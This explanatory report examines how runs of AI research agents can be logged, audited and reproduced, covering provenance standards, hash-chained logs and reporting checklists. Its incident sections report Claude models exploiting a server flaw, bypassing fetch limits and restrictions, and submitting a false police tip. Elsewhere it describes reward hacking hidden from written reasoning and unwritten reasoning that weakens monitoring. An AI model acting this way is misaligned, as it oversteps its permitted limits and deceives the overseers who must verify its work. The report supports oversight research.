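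Terminal-Bench 2.1 was the closest test to a chain of scripts. Qwen 3.7-Plus, a model from Alibaba, solved 69.7% of the benchmark's tasks in Claude Code alone and 77.2% when LongHorizon-Harness controlled Claude Code. On WeaveBench, whose 114 tasks combine the command line with graphical programs, the rate rose from 51.8% to 80.7%. In a set of 34 desktop tasks, the number Claude Opus 4.7 solved rose from 7 to 12, but in that test the new harness also gave it more ways to control the computer.

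In one WeaveBench task, an agent running in Claude Code alone recognised that a dialog box was not responding, but kept returning to it for more than 400 steps. In LongHorizon-Harness, the manager recorded the failed attempt and the evidence still missing. Later executors looked directly for that evidence, and the score rose from 0.59 to 0.92.

The auditor accounted for between 19% and 38% of the tokens, depending on the benchmark. The new harness used 2.3 times as many tokens as Claude Code alone on WeaveBench but 24% fewer on Terminal-Bench, where it presumably avoided a lot of wasted work. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the audit, because the harness introduced the manager and the fresh contexts at the same time. Performance on several kinds of short analytical task improved little or got worse. Ma and colleagues explain that an audit can detect a wrong result but can't give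 the model an ability it lacks. If the model can't handle missing blood pressure readings correctly, an auditor running on the same model may well approve the mistake.

### Effects that no rollback undoes

In another of their tests, an agent had to document the broken formulas in a spreadsheet and then repair them. In Claude Code alone, it started editing before it had finished documenting the errors. Keeping a copy of the original would have solved that problem, but a copy can't undo effects outside the agent's workspace.

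Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes real cases. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. They also used link-shortening services to get past the limits of their web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

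Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 used a web form to send Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions ruled out logins, purchases, personal data and destructive submissions, but not forms in general. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and the police criticised a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it. Returning the model to a checkpoint would have erased the tip from its context but not from the police inbox. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

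A rollback can cause an agent to repeat a change to an outside system. If an agent adds rows to a shared database, the confirmation gets lost, and the agent retries or returns to an earlier checkpoint, the database may end up with the rows twice. In one benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite, a simple retry after a lost confirmation duplicated the effect in 53% of trials. In another, an idempotency key (a unique label that lets the receiving system recognise a repeated request) cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. However, an agent that rewrites its request after a rollback may produce a different key, and the system will then treat the request as new. The estimates from the 95 failures don't cover this risk, because none of those runs changed an outside system.

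It is safer to keep such effects out of the agent's reach. In the blood pressure study, the agent could work in a sandbox with no internet access and a database account that can read but not write. Blocking the connection stops the agent from submitting any online form, including one that the writer of a list of forbidden actions forgot, as with the police form. The agent would also lose access to online documentation and new software packages unless the researcher approved particular addresses. If it had to send anything out, such as a question to a clinic, the harness could hold the message until someone approved it.

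The raw files, patients_raw.csv and visits.csv, should be read-only, and the agent should not be able to change that from inside the sandbox. The scripts would write their output to a separate folder. This would not prevent the faulty join, which happens entirely inside the workspace. But a researcher who discovers it a month later can correct join.py, delete everything in the output folder and rebuild the study from data that the agent could not have altered.

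## Why is a run hard to audit even when it is logged?

Some results need no audit of the run that produced them. For example, an agent can write a mathematical proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The agent's dead ends don't matter, because Lean rejects a faulty step whatever produced it. People still have to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they wanted to prove, but they only need to read the statement and its definitions to do so.

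The blood pressure study has no such checker. If the report gives a drop of 0.8 points per visit, a reader cannot tell from that number whether it comes from 1,000 patients or from 1,300 rows, or whether it was the agent's first regression or its twentieth. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, contrasts this with a DeepMind project on knot theory. A neural network found patterns that suggested conjectures, and mathematicians then proved the theorems, so nobody had to understand how the network worked. Mo argues that in fields without proofs, an observable record of the work has to take the proof's place. One evaluation that Mo cites examined two AI Scientist systems and found favourable choices of dataset, test data leaking into training, misused metrics and results selected after the fact. These faults were easy to miss in the finished papers, and finding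 them required the logs and code.

Ding and colleagues use a "verification ladder" to rank the checks available to different kinds of research. They ask whether passing a check guarantees that the claim is true, and whether an agent could pass it with a false claim.

| Tier | Strongest independent check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Formal proof checker | theorem proving |
| II | Tests that run the code | coding agents |
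| III | Physical measurement or simulator | automated laboratories |
| IV | Comparison with cited sources | literature reviews |
| V | Proxy score or a trained verifier | agents that optimise an internal metric |
| VI | Judgment of a human expert | work shared between people and AI |
| VII | Messages between agents, logs | multi-agent systems |
| VIII | The model's own judgment | a language model as judge |

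According to Ding and colleagues, most research by language-model agents relies on the lower tiers. A single study can use several tiers. In the blood pressure study, an assertion about the number of rows is a tier II check, but it covers only the join. A statistician, at tier VI, would have to judge whether it was right to drop patients with missing readings.

The order in the middle of the ladder is debatable, because a statistician might notice the duplicated patients, which no comparison with cited sources would reveal. The ladder makes more sense as a ranking of how hard it is for a false claim to pass each check than of how much each check can find. Logs are near the bottom because they record what happened without testing whether the claim is true. They are mainly useful to the expert at tier VI, who has little other evidence.

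### What developers publish

An outside auditor first needs access to the record. Ding and colleagues examined the papers and public materials for 24 runnable research systems and noted what the developers had released or disclosed.

| Released or disclosed | Systems (of 24) |
|---|---|
| Code | 20 (83%) |
| Prompts | 17 (71%) |
| How results were selected | 16 (67%) |
| Seeds or execution traces | 9 (38%) |
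| A method for checking that ideas are new | 9 (38%) |

A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices so that they repeat. It serves a different purpose from a trace. Of the systems in the full list, eight released traces and three released seeds, and two of these released both. The code is also less useful for an audit than the 83% suggests. Other people can use it to run the system again, but this produces a new run with new scripts and doesn't show them the run behind the published result.

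Ding and colleagues note limits to these figures. One person did the coding, and a second person checked only ten systems, using abstracts instead of full papers. The two agreed 90% of the time on which artifacts the developers had released, but only 60% on novelty checks and on the selection of results. Nobody tested whether the released code runs. The search for papers ended in June 2026, so the rates will soon be out of date.

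The sample is also small. Even if the 24 systems were a random sample, the true share that release seeds or traces could be between about 21% and 57%. Ding and colleagues included five systems from chemistry and materials science for contrast, and without those the share is 42%. The exact percentages therefore seem unreliable, but the finding that developers publish code much more often than records of runs still seems solid.

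### More than anyone can read

Even a complete log can take too long to review. Mo gives the example of an agent that tries 10,000 configurations overnight. A person who spent one minute checking each would need 167 hours, or about four working weeks. Agents can also run for days or weeks at a time, and runs that long may be too much for a scientist to review.

In the Villanova study of failed multi-agent runs, Wang and colleagues left out seven traces of more than 200,000 characters "because nobody, human or model, reads those in one pass". A trace of that length has roughly 33,000 words and takes more than two hours to read at a normal pace. Six of the seven came from a set of 19 traces. The study's findings on where errors enter therefore come from the shorter runs, although long runs most need an audit.

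Reading a sample of the log doesn't help much if a single step decided the outcome. An auditor who reads 50 random steps out of 500 has a 10% chance of seeing that step, and may not recognise it. In the failed website task on Terminal-Bench, the decisive step was a command that printed nothing. Finding the step is clearly hard even with the whole trace available. Ding and colleagues cite 2025 research in which even the best models correctly located the failing step in a multi-agent trace only about 14% of the time, though current models may do better.

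The auditor could skip the log and find the faulty join by reading only the five final scripts, which might take an hour. But the scripts would not show how the agent arrived at them.

### A path that nobody planned

With a workflow manager such as Snakemake, an auditor can compare what ran with the graph that a person specified beforehand. An agent chooses its steps during the run, so there is often no plan to compare them with. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) compares auditing an agent with distributed tracing, which engineers use to follow a request from one online service to the next. An agent's auditor instead has to reconstruct the decision path that links an action to the prompts, retrieved information, tool calls and delegated work that led to it.

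Suppose a fifth of the later blood pressure readings are missing and the final regression covers only the patients with complete data. The log shows a count of the missing readings and then a script that drops those patients. This is a common choice and may be fine. But if the agent had first filled in the missing values, found no significant effect and only then dropped the patients, the result of the same script would be much less credible. The auditor has to establish why one step followed another, but the log may record only their order.

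A run is harder to audit from its outputs alone. Ding and colleagues describe a study in which people gave a coding agent feedback based only on the visible results of its programs. The agent never fully completed the task, because many different faults in the code could produce the same visible result. It made progress again once the feedback also drew on the code. An auditor who sees only report.pdf likewise has to judge the code by its results.

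### Evidence in several places

The record of a run is often spread over several systems. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a framework for scientific agents, the trace is split among checkpoints, memory files and version control (software that stores successive versions of files). The framework's AI agents assemble these into a timeline, an approach covered in "Can other AI systems do the auditing?".

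Without such help, even a simple question can take a lot of work. Suppose the auditor wants to know which version of clean.py produced the data for the regression. The agent edited the script at 14:02, ran it at 14:05, edited it again at 14:09 and saved it to version control at 14:10. The version that ran at 14:05 was never in version control, so an auditor who relies on version control alone will read the wrong script. To recover the right one, the auditor has to take the last version saved before 14:02 and apply the 14:02 edit by hand, which is possible only if the trace contains the full text of that edit.

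The format of a log also affects how easily it can be audited. *EAIR* (2026) examined 100 public traces from seven agent frameworks, ranging from two to 515 steps. Of these, 64 were plain text, 27 were sequences of messages and only nine were structured records. An auditor can query a structured record for every command that wrote to analysis.csv. Searching plain text for the file name misses any script that builds the name from parts or writes to every file in the folder.

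### What the log leaves out

A log of commands and outputs doesn't contain everything that affected the result. The same script can behave differently under another software version. For example, version 3.6.0 of the programming language R changed how the function sample() draws at random, so a script with the same seed can select different patients before and after the update. An auditor who has only the script and its output can't tell why the selections differ. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of well-known papers on agent benchmarks, which found that none of the papers fully specified the software environment of their tests.

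Caches cause a similar problem. A cache is a stored copy that saves a program from fetching the same data again. If download.py finds last month's copy of the patient table, it may load that copy and print "10,000 patients", just as it would after a new download. The auditor would then wrongly conclude that the study used current data.

The log can also contain more than the model received. Suppose clean.py prints a row count of 1,000 at step 12, the harness then replaces the first 30 steps with a summary that omits the count, and join.py prints a row count of 1,300 at step 40. The model never had both numbers in its context at once, but an auditor who reads the full log may conclude that the agent ignored an obvious mismatch. A more careful model might have made the same mistake, so the remedy is a better summary or an assertion that checks the row count.

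Some agents also keep notes from one run to the next. An agent may rely on a note from last year saying that visits.csv leaves out phone appointments, although the hospital has included them since January. The current trace may contain the note, but the evidence for it is in an older run's trace, which the auditor may not have. Ding and colleagues point out that software usually retrieves such notes by how closely their text matches the current question. An outdated note and its replacement match almost equally well, so the agent may receive the wrong one with no warning.

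The layout of a prompt can affect the result. Ding and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which changing only the formatting moved a model's score by up to 76 points. Current models are probably less sensitive, but an auditor can't rule out this effect without the exact text the model received.

The record may also omit work that the agent delegated. Suppose the main agent hands the data cleaning to a sub-agent, a second agent that works in its own context, and gets back "Done, 1,000 patients remain". If the harness saved only the main agent's trace, that message is all the auditor has about the cleaning. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) covers the extreme case where agent names are missing or someone has removed sensitive parts of the log. Existing tools for analysing traces then stop working, and the auditor has only the final text. Medical logs can easily require such removals.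 If an agent prints the first five rows of a patient table, the log contains five patients' data, which the hospital would have to remove before an outsider could read the log.

It isn't clear how common incomplete logs are. *Auditable Agents* (2026), a position paper, argues that most public agent software would not meet the requirements of an audit. It relies on indirect evidence from a security scan of agent software, with six well-known open-source projects as the detailed example, and argues that software with basic security gaps is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but a project can have security gaps and still keep complete logs.

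### Abandoned attempts and repeated runs

Abandoned attempts are often the hardest to recover. An agent can run a regression from the command line without saving a script, and the next regression may overwrite the results in estimates.csv. The project folder then contains the results of one regression, even if the agent tried six. The trace still shows the other five if the harness saved the output as well as the commands.

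If a researcher starts the agent five times and keeps the run with the most convincing result, even a complete log of that run would not show the other four. In the survey by Ding and colleagues, a third of the systems did not disclose how their developers had selected the results, but the survey lists this kind of selection as a plausible risk, not a documented failure.

Repeating the run is not a reliable way to check the log, because a model can make a different choice each time. If the original run dropped the patients with missing readings and five new runs fill those readings in, the original log may still be accurate. The new runs do show that the result depends on a choice the agent could easily have made differently. Mo adds that providers can change a model without announcing it, so an auditor who repeats the run a year later may unknowingly be using a different model. Ding and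 colleagues cite an attempt to replicate 18 published studies that relied on language models. Some could not be run, and none of the others reproduced fully.

### Answers that no agent gave

An auditor can also blame the wrong part of the system. Wang and colleagues found this by accident in Who&When, a public collection of failed multi-agent runs. People had labelled each run with the agent responsible for the failure and its decisive mistake. Fifty-eight of the runs used Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator agent directs others that browse the web, read files and write code.

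In 26 of those 58 runs (45%), the model provider's content filter blocked a routine request by the orchestrator to review the team's progress. The provider returned an error and the run ended. In 25 of the 26, the harness then printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced. Four of these 25 failures are labelled as the orchestrator's fault, and the other 21 as the fault of another agent, usually the web browser. None of the 126 runs from the other system in the collection ended this way.

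This is one of the study's most reliable results, because the crashes were found with a simple text search of all 184 raw traces, which anyone can repeat, while a language model did the rest of the annotation. The labels aren't necessarily wrong, because the web agent may have made a serious mistake before the crash. But the run might have recovered from it, and nobody can know what answer the agents would have given. Developers use these labels to test tools that find the cause of a failure, so a tool can score well by attributing the failure to the web agent when the content filter ended the run.

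The same could happen in the blood pressure study. Suppose the run reaches its time limit while the agent is still fixing the join, and the harness then fills a report template from the latest estimates.csv. The report would look finished, although the agent never decided that its analysis was ready. The log would contain the time limit, but an auditor looking for the agent's mistakes could easily overlook it.

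### The agent's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but this text may not reflect what actually led to the action. If the harness saves it, an auditor might read "I'll drop these patients because their readings seem to be missing at random" and still not know whether that was why the agent dropped them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from across the field, recommends monitoring the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but calls the method imperfect and possibly fragile.

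Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a good score without doing the task properly. The model left 11.2% of its reward hacks unmentioned in its reasoning at the start of training and 36.4% by the end, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

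Over the same period, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. An auditor who only searched the reasoning for such terms would have concluded that the model was becoming more honest. In a comparable run where the penalty did not take the reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The percentages come from a small run that was not part of any production model, so they don't carry over to the agents that researchers use.

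Models can also do more reasoning without writing it down. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated. In one test, models had to solve maths problems with no written working. According to ifeng's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. Deciding to drop patients with missing readings takes far less thought, so a model could make such a decision without leaving any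 written reasoning.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also predicts that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. It bases this on how well models can reason without writing the steps down and how well they can control what they write. The study acknowledges that both are imperfect proxies, because a model that can hide its reasoning won't necessarily do so.

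The auditor could ask the agent afterwards why it dropped the patients, but Mo considers this much weaker than asking a human colleague. People can't fully explain their decisions either, but scientists, unlike agents, risk losing their reputation or job if they give unreliable answers. The agent's reply is also new text that a model writes after the fact from whatever part of the record it receives.

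The written reasoning is still worth reading, because an admission is much stronger evidence than the lack of one. Even at the end of Google's training run, the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its reward hacks. An auditor has found a serious problem if an agent writes that it will try other regressions until one is significant, but has learned little if the agent writes nothing of the kind. The reasoning can also contain claims to test against the files, such as the agent's note that each patient appears only once.

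## What has to be recorded to reconstruct a run?

To reconstruct the blood pressure study, an auditor has to find out which version of each script ran, which files it read and wrote, and what was in the model's context when the model wrote the script. A trace may hold all of this as unstructured text, but a program can search the trace reliably only if the files, the executions and the links between them have standard names.

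### PROV, a standard vocabulary

*PROV-DM* (2013), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, describes what happened in the past using three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as one version of a data file. An activity takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities, such as one execution of the script join.py. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity. Agents can be people, organisations or software, so the term covers the researcher as well as the AI.

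In PROV-N, the standard's notation for human readers, a record of the join step could look like this (the prefix "ex" marks names made up for the example):

```
entity(ex:patients_clean)
entity(ex:visits)
entity(ex:analysis)
entity(ex:join_script, [prov:type='prov:Plan'])
activity(ex:run_join, 2026-11-03T15:20:00, 2026-11-03T15:20:02)
agent(ex:ai_agent, [prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent'])
agent(ex:researcher, [prov:type='prov:Person'])

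used(ex:run_join, ex:patients_clean)
used(ex:run_join, ex:visits)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:analysis, ex:run_join)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:analysis, ex:patients_clean)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:analysis, ex:visits)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:run_join, ex:ai_agent, ex:join_script)
actedOnBehalfOf(ex:ai_agent, ex:researcher)
```

The upper block lists what took part in the step, and the lower block lists the relations. The script is a plan, PROV's term for the steps an agent intends to follow. The last line expresses delegation, meaning that the researcher keeps some responsibility for what the AI agent does.

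The relations lead from a result back to its origins, so a program can start at analysis.csv and follow them to the hospital database. W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) gives a similar example, in which a blogger suspects an error in a newspaper's chart and follows the record back to a government dataset, a list of regions and the person who combined them.

If the agent corrects join.py and runs it again, the resulting analysis.csv is a new entity, even though the file name stays the same. PROV can mark it as a revision of the old one. An auditor could also use such a record to find which version of clean.py produced the data for the regression.

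"Derived from" is a stronger claim than "used". In W3C's example, a painter mixes a colour but never applies it to the canvas, so the painting doesn't derive from that paint. Similarly, join.py might open a list of clinics and ignore it. Software that monitors which files a script opens can record use and generation automatically, but establishing derivation requires analysing the code.

The record above would be equally accurate for the faulty join. But PROV allows extra attributes on entities, so the harness could record each file's row count. The record would then show 1,000 rows going into the join and 1,300 coming out.

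### What agents add

In an ordinary workflow, a person writes a script such as join.py before the run, so the record only has to identify the script. When a model writes the script during the run, the record must also include the text that led to it.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV for this purpose. It represents each call to a model as an activity that uses a prompt and a specific model, with its settings, and generates a response. Each use of a tool is another activity, linked to the model calls that informed it. The agent's decision is an entity, like a data file, so later activities can use it, which connects it to the rest of the workflow.

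Suppose one of the model's responses contains a decision to drop the patients with missing readings. A query could follow the links forward from that decision to estimates.csv and report.pdf, or backward to the response, the prompt before it and the data the prompt was based on.

Souza and colleagues designed the scheme around a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer, a physics model predicts the effect of several possible settings, a program scores them, and an agent running on GPT-4o picks one. Each choice feeds into the next, so a bad choice at layer 2 can affect every layer above it. The team demonstrated queries that trace a bad choice back to its source and forward to all later layers. They used a workflow that imitates the printing process, because the live connection to the sensors was unfinished. The demonstration shows that the queries are possible, but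 not how complete the records would be in routine use. The first implementation saved only the agent's name and identifier, although the scheme has room for more.

Tool calls are usually captured with a wrapper that saves a function's inputs and outputs. This suits an agent with many specialised tools better than a coding agent, which does most of its work through one tool that runs commands. For the join step, the wrapper would save "python join.py" and the script's printed output, but not the names of the files the script opened. Capturing those names would also require monitoring the file system, and the software behind PROV-AGENT can do both.

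Recording the order of events doesn't explain why the agent chose one step over another. Alnasir (2026), in *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows*, argues that a record of a model's decision needs at least the model version, the input state, the rule or threshold, and the branch that followed. An agent often has no explicit rule, and its written reasoning may not reflect what led to the choice. Having the agent put the rule in the code can help. If a line in clean.py fills in missing readings when more than 20% are missing, the saved script documents the threshold.

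Decisions can also take shape in messages between agents. Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-Ray Experimentation*, kept every message between one scientist and a team of Claude Code agents during three experiments, totaling more than 50 active hours, at a synchrotron, a source of intense X-rays. The transcripts also recorded the old and new text, time and author of each file edit, which made it possible to link an idea to the decision that adopted it, the edit that implemented it and the result. About half of all decisions drew on input from another participant, as did 59% to 68% of error corrections. These percentages are approximate because AI models did most of the linking, but a log of only the agent that ran the final command would clearly have missed many of these contributions.

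Each sub-agent needs its own record of the work delegated to it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses PROV's delegation relation to record that the sub-agent acts on behalf of the main agent, which acts on behalf of a person. If a sub-agent cleans the patient data and reports "Done, 1,000 patients remain", the auditor can then trace that message to the commands the sub-agent ran.

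A complete graph of influences still doesn't show that the result is justified. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, distinguish what influenced a decision from what supports it. The agent's note that each patient appears only once, for example, influenced the regression but didn't support it, because the note was false for analysis.csv. Links from individual claims to their evidence must therefore be recorded separately, as covered in "How can a reported number be traced to the run that produced it?"

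### A minimum record for each step

PROV standardizes the form of a record but leaves most of its contents open. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) prints a record from a chemistry workflow on the supercomputer Frontier. The record identifies the task, the workflow and the larger campaign, and lists the input values and the result, which is the energy needed to break one carbon–hydrogen bond. It also includes the start and end times, 0.06 seconds apart, the machine, the processor load and the status "FINISHED". It has no fields for the code or the software environment. That may be acceptable when the code is in a repository before the run starts, but an agent may write its script just before the run and overwrite it soon afterward.

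The record can identify a file by its hash, a short string computed from the file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces a hash of 64 characters. Changing a single digit in analysis.csv gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to produce two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

A usable minimum for the join step combines such task records with what Mo asks researchers to report about the agent:

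| Field | Contents for the join step | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Step and parent step | step 40, continuing from step 39 | What did this step build on? |
| Instruction | the full text sent to the model | What information did the model have? |
| Model and harness | names, exact versions, settings, date of access | What wrote the script? |
| Exact code | join.py as it ran, and the command that started it | What ran? |
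| Environment | versions of Python and its packages, operating system | With which software did it run? |
| Input hashes | patients_clean.csv and visits.csv | Which data did it read? |
| Output hashes | analysis.csv and the printed text | What did it produce, and what did the model receive? |
| Seed | none, because the join makes no random choices | Can someone repeat the random choices? |
| Exit status | 0, meaning no error | Did the script finish normally? |
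| Time | start and end | When did it run, and before or after which edits? |

The parent step matters because a run can branch. If the harness returns to a checkpoint after step 12, the next step might be numbered 41, but its parent is step 12. An auditor who assumed it followed step 40 would think the model had information that was no longer in its context.

The record must include the instruction as the model received it, including any summary that replaced earlier steps. A product name is too vague to identify the model, because the provider can change the model behind it. Mo therefore asks for the exact version, the date and address of access, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks its words.

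Together, the hashes let the harness detect the outdated result that Barnes describes. The record of regress.py contains the hash of the analysis.csv that it read. If the agent later edits clean.py and rebuilds analysis.csv, the hash of the current file no longer matches, and the harness can mark estimates.csv as out of date. File times are less reliable, because saving an unchanged file changes its time but not its hash.

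None of these fields would reveal the faulty join, because its exit status is 0 and its hashes are correct. The record only lets an auditor who suspects the join find the right script, run it on the right files and count the rows.

### How this compares with a reporting checklist

Ding and colleagues propose an eight-item checklist for papers about research agents. It covers what a reader needs to judge a published result, so it overlaps only partly with the step records. The records would supply the code, the seeds and traces, and, if they include the researcher's messages, the points at which people intervened. In the survey behind the checklist, these points were reported for 88% of the 24 systems, the highest rate of any item.

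Establishing the number of attempts and the rule for selecting among them requires a list of all runs, not just the records of one. Showing that a hypothesis was fixed in advance requires a document dated before the first step. The remaining items are the method for checking novelty, the source and strength of the baseline (the existing method used for comparison), and a reviewer independent of the system that made the claim. A log can contain evidence on these, but someone has to judge whether the baseline was fair.

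The checklist also sets minimum standards for evidence. A link to a code repository must come with the environment, scripts and data needed to rerun the result. A trace must include the seed, prompts, tool calls, model and outputs, so a screenshot or an excerpt from the transcript doesn't count. The survey's own figure of 38% is based on a much looser standard, which counts any system that released either seeds or traces.

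### Existing formats

No single format covers the whole minimum record. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring programs, represents a run as nested, timed events called spans. Its conventions for generative AI standardize the field names for model calls and tool calls, and OpenInference does much the same. In 2025, OpenTelemetry still labelled these conventions as in development, so field names can change between releases, and a log should state which release it follows.

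*Human–AI Interactions as First-Class Data* (2026) notes that tracing formats of this kind are organised around the model call or the agent's action. A span for the join step would contain the command and its duration, but it would not show that analysis.csv came from visits.csv unless someone added a tag for it. Another laboratory might name that tag differently.

RO-Crate is a format for packaging a folder of research data with a description that software can read. Workflow Run RO-Crate extends it to describe how a computation ran, and has a simple version for programs run without a workflow manager, which fits an agent's scripts quite well. It is a format for the finished package, so something else has to collect the information during the run.

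AiiDA, a workflow system from computational materials science, collects provenance during the run. According to Luthra and colleagues, it records the dependencies between computations and the logic of their execution. But it only covers calculations run through AiiDA, so it misses a script that an agent starts directly from the command line. Luthra and colleagues add that existing provenance systems record what was executed much better than why decisions were made and who was responsible for them.

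Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, propose using OpenTelemetry to record the details of execution, PROV to describe how the final files were produced, and RO-Crate to package everything for readers. A separate layer would connect them through stable identifiers for each artifact. Such a layer seems necessary because different tools record fragments that don't fit together on their own. *ProvCards* (2026) lists the lack of any mechanism for identifying, exchanging and combining these fragments among the main obstacles in scientific workflows. Hashes also help connect the records, because an OpenTelemetry span and an RO-Crate that contain the same hash refer to the same file, even if the tools named it differently.

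### Replaying, re-executing and asking again

People use "reproduce" for three procedures that test different things.

| Procedure | What agreement shows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Replay the recorded run | the record contains what the model received | the code, the data and the choices |
| Re-execute the saved code | this code and data give the reported result | the code and the choices |
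| Ask an agent to do the task again | the result survives a fresh set of choices | a mistake that both runs share |

In a replay, the harness rebuilds the context for each step from the record and reads the model's reply from the record instead of calling the model. If the harness saved a hash of each context during the original run, it can compare that hash with the hash of the rebuilt context. A mismatch means that the model received something that is missing from the record, such as a note from an earlier project.

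To re-execute the code, a colleague runs the five saved scripts on the same raw data in the same environment. The faulty chain would give 1,300 rows and a t-value of 2.05 every time, so a matching result confirms only where the number came from. If the result differs, the likely causes are a changed file, a different software version or a command that the agent typed without saving. Comparing hashes can be too strict, because a PDF that contains its creation date has a new hash each time and some calculations round differently on different processors. Comparing the estimates to a reasonable number of digits makes more sense.

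Running the agent again from the original instruction tests whether the result depends on its choices. If one run excludes patients with missing readings, another fills in the gaps, and both find a decline of about 0.8 points per visit, the result doesn't depend on that decision. If they disagree, neither is necessarily wrong, but the report should say that the answer depends on how the analyst treats missing data. Agreement is weak evidence when the same model does both runs, because it may repeat a mistake, as Claude did in the Moorfields eye study. A different model or a person makes a better second analyst. When nobody can fix the seed, as with most models that run on a provider's servers, Mo recommends doing several runs and reporting how much they vary.

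Barnes includes all three kinds of evidence in the PROOF Ladder, a six-level scale for AI-assisted computations. At the lowest level, the results are under version control and a person has checked them. At the highest, a public archive holds the change history and prompt transcripts, an independent agent has regenerated the analysis, and several outside researchers have confirmed this with digital signatures. The scale only measures how well the researchers controlled and documented what the AI did, so even the highest level doesn't certify that the result is true.

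### A pipeline instead of a finished figure

A run can be re-executed only if the saved code covers every step from raw data to report. An agent asked to "make a figure of blood pressure against visits" may load the data in an interactive session, remove a few outliers, adjust the axes and save an image. The figure may look fine, but no script exists to reproduce it.

Barnes's general rule is to prefer deterministic code to prompts wherever possible. In practice, this means asking the agent for a pipeline that produces the figure rather than for the figure itself. In the blood pressure study, one command would run all five scripts in order, starting from the raw files. Before accepting the report, the researcher would delete every intermediate file, run that command in a clean environment and check that it produces the same estimates. This check takes little effort and exposes missing scripts,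 outdated files and numbers that depend on something left over in the agent's session.

Luthra and colleagues organised their X-ray experiments in a similar way. The agents interpreted the scientist's goals and coordinated the work, while established scientific software controlled the instrument, analysed the data and chose the next measurement point. An auditor could therefore concentrate on how the agents had used that software.

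When the model itself does part of the analysis, such as reading doctors' notes to find out which patients smoke, that part can't be fully deterministic. The researcher can save the model's answers as a data file, with the prompt and the model version, and start the pipeline from that file. Others can then rerun the later steps exactly and check a sample of the answers against the notes.

With a clean pipeline, the trace is much less important for repeating the result. But the pipeline leaves out abandoned attempts, such as earlier regressions, so auditors need the trace just as much to find out how the agent arrived at that result.

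### Making changes to the record visible

A log is weaker evidence if someone could have edited it afterwards. Yin and colleagues suggest an append-only log, in which the software can add entries but not change or delete them. If the agent replaces an estimate, the old one stays and a new entry records the replacement.

A hash chain makes violations of this rule visible. The harness computes each entry's hash from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash. If someone later removes one of the abandoned regressions from the log, a program that recomputes the hashes will find that the next entry's hash no longer matches.

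Even with the chain, a person who controls the entire log could delete the regression and recompute all the later hashes in less than a second. The latest hash therefore has to be sent at regular intervals to a place that person can't alter, such as a server at the hospital or a colleague's inbox. Anyone can then check the log against the deposited hash, and a rewritten log will not match. A digital signature from a key that neither the agent nor the researcher holds serves the same purpose. These measures reveal later changes to entries, but they can't detect an entry that was false when it was recorded.

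Few developers seem to produce traces that reveal tampering or carry outside confirmation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on tracing agents and found little reporting of either. Their selection was not exhaustive, so they may have missed systems with such protection.

The recorder should also run where the agent cannot alter it or its logs. A log written by the agent carries the same risk of false claims as its final report, and the agent could delete it by accident while tidying the folder. The danger is greater if an agent can modify its own software, because it could then remove the checks that made its earlier work verifiable, as Ding and colleagues warn. Souza and colleagues send their records to a database outside the computing job. To avoid slowing down the computation, they hold messages in memory and send them in batches. A crash could therefore lose the last batch,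 which may contain the most important steps.

A recorder in the harness captures only what passes through the harness. A recorder in the kernel, the core of the operating system, can capture more because the kernel handles every request to open a file. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes CamFlow, which records the flow of information through a whole system in this way, and AgentSight, which matches an agent's exchanges with its model to their effects in the kernel. A kernel recorder would show that join.py opened visits.csv, even if the script assembled the file name from parts, but not why it opened the file.

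Barnes recommends a supervision log that records every file change and its time, whether the agent or a person made it. Otherwise, a correction the researcher made by hand in analysis.csv would look like an unexplained change by the agent.

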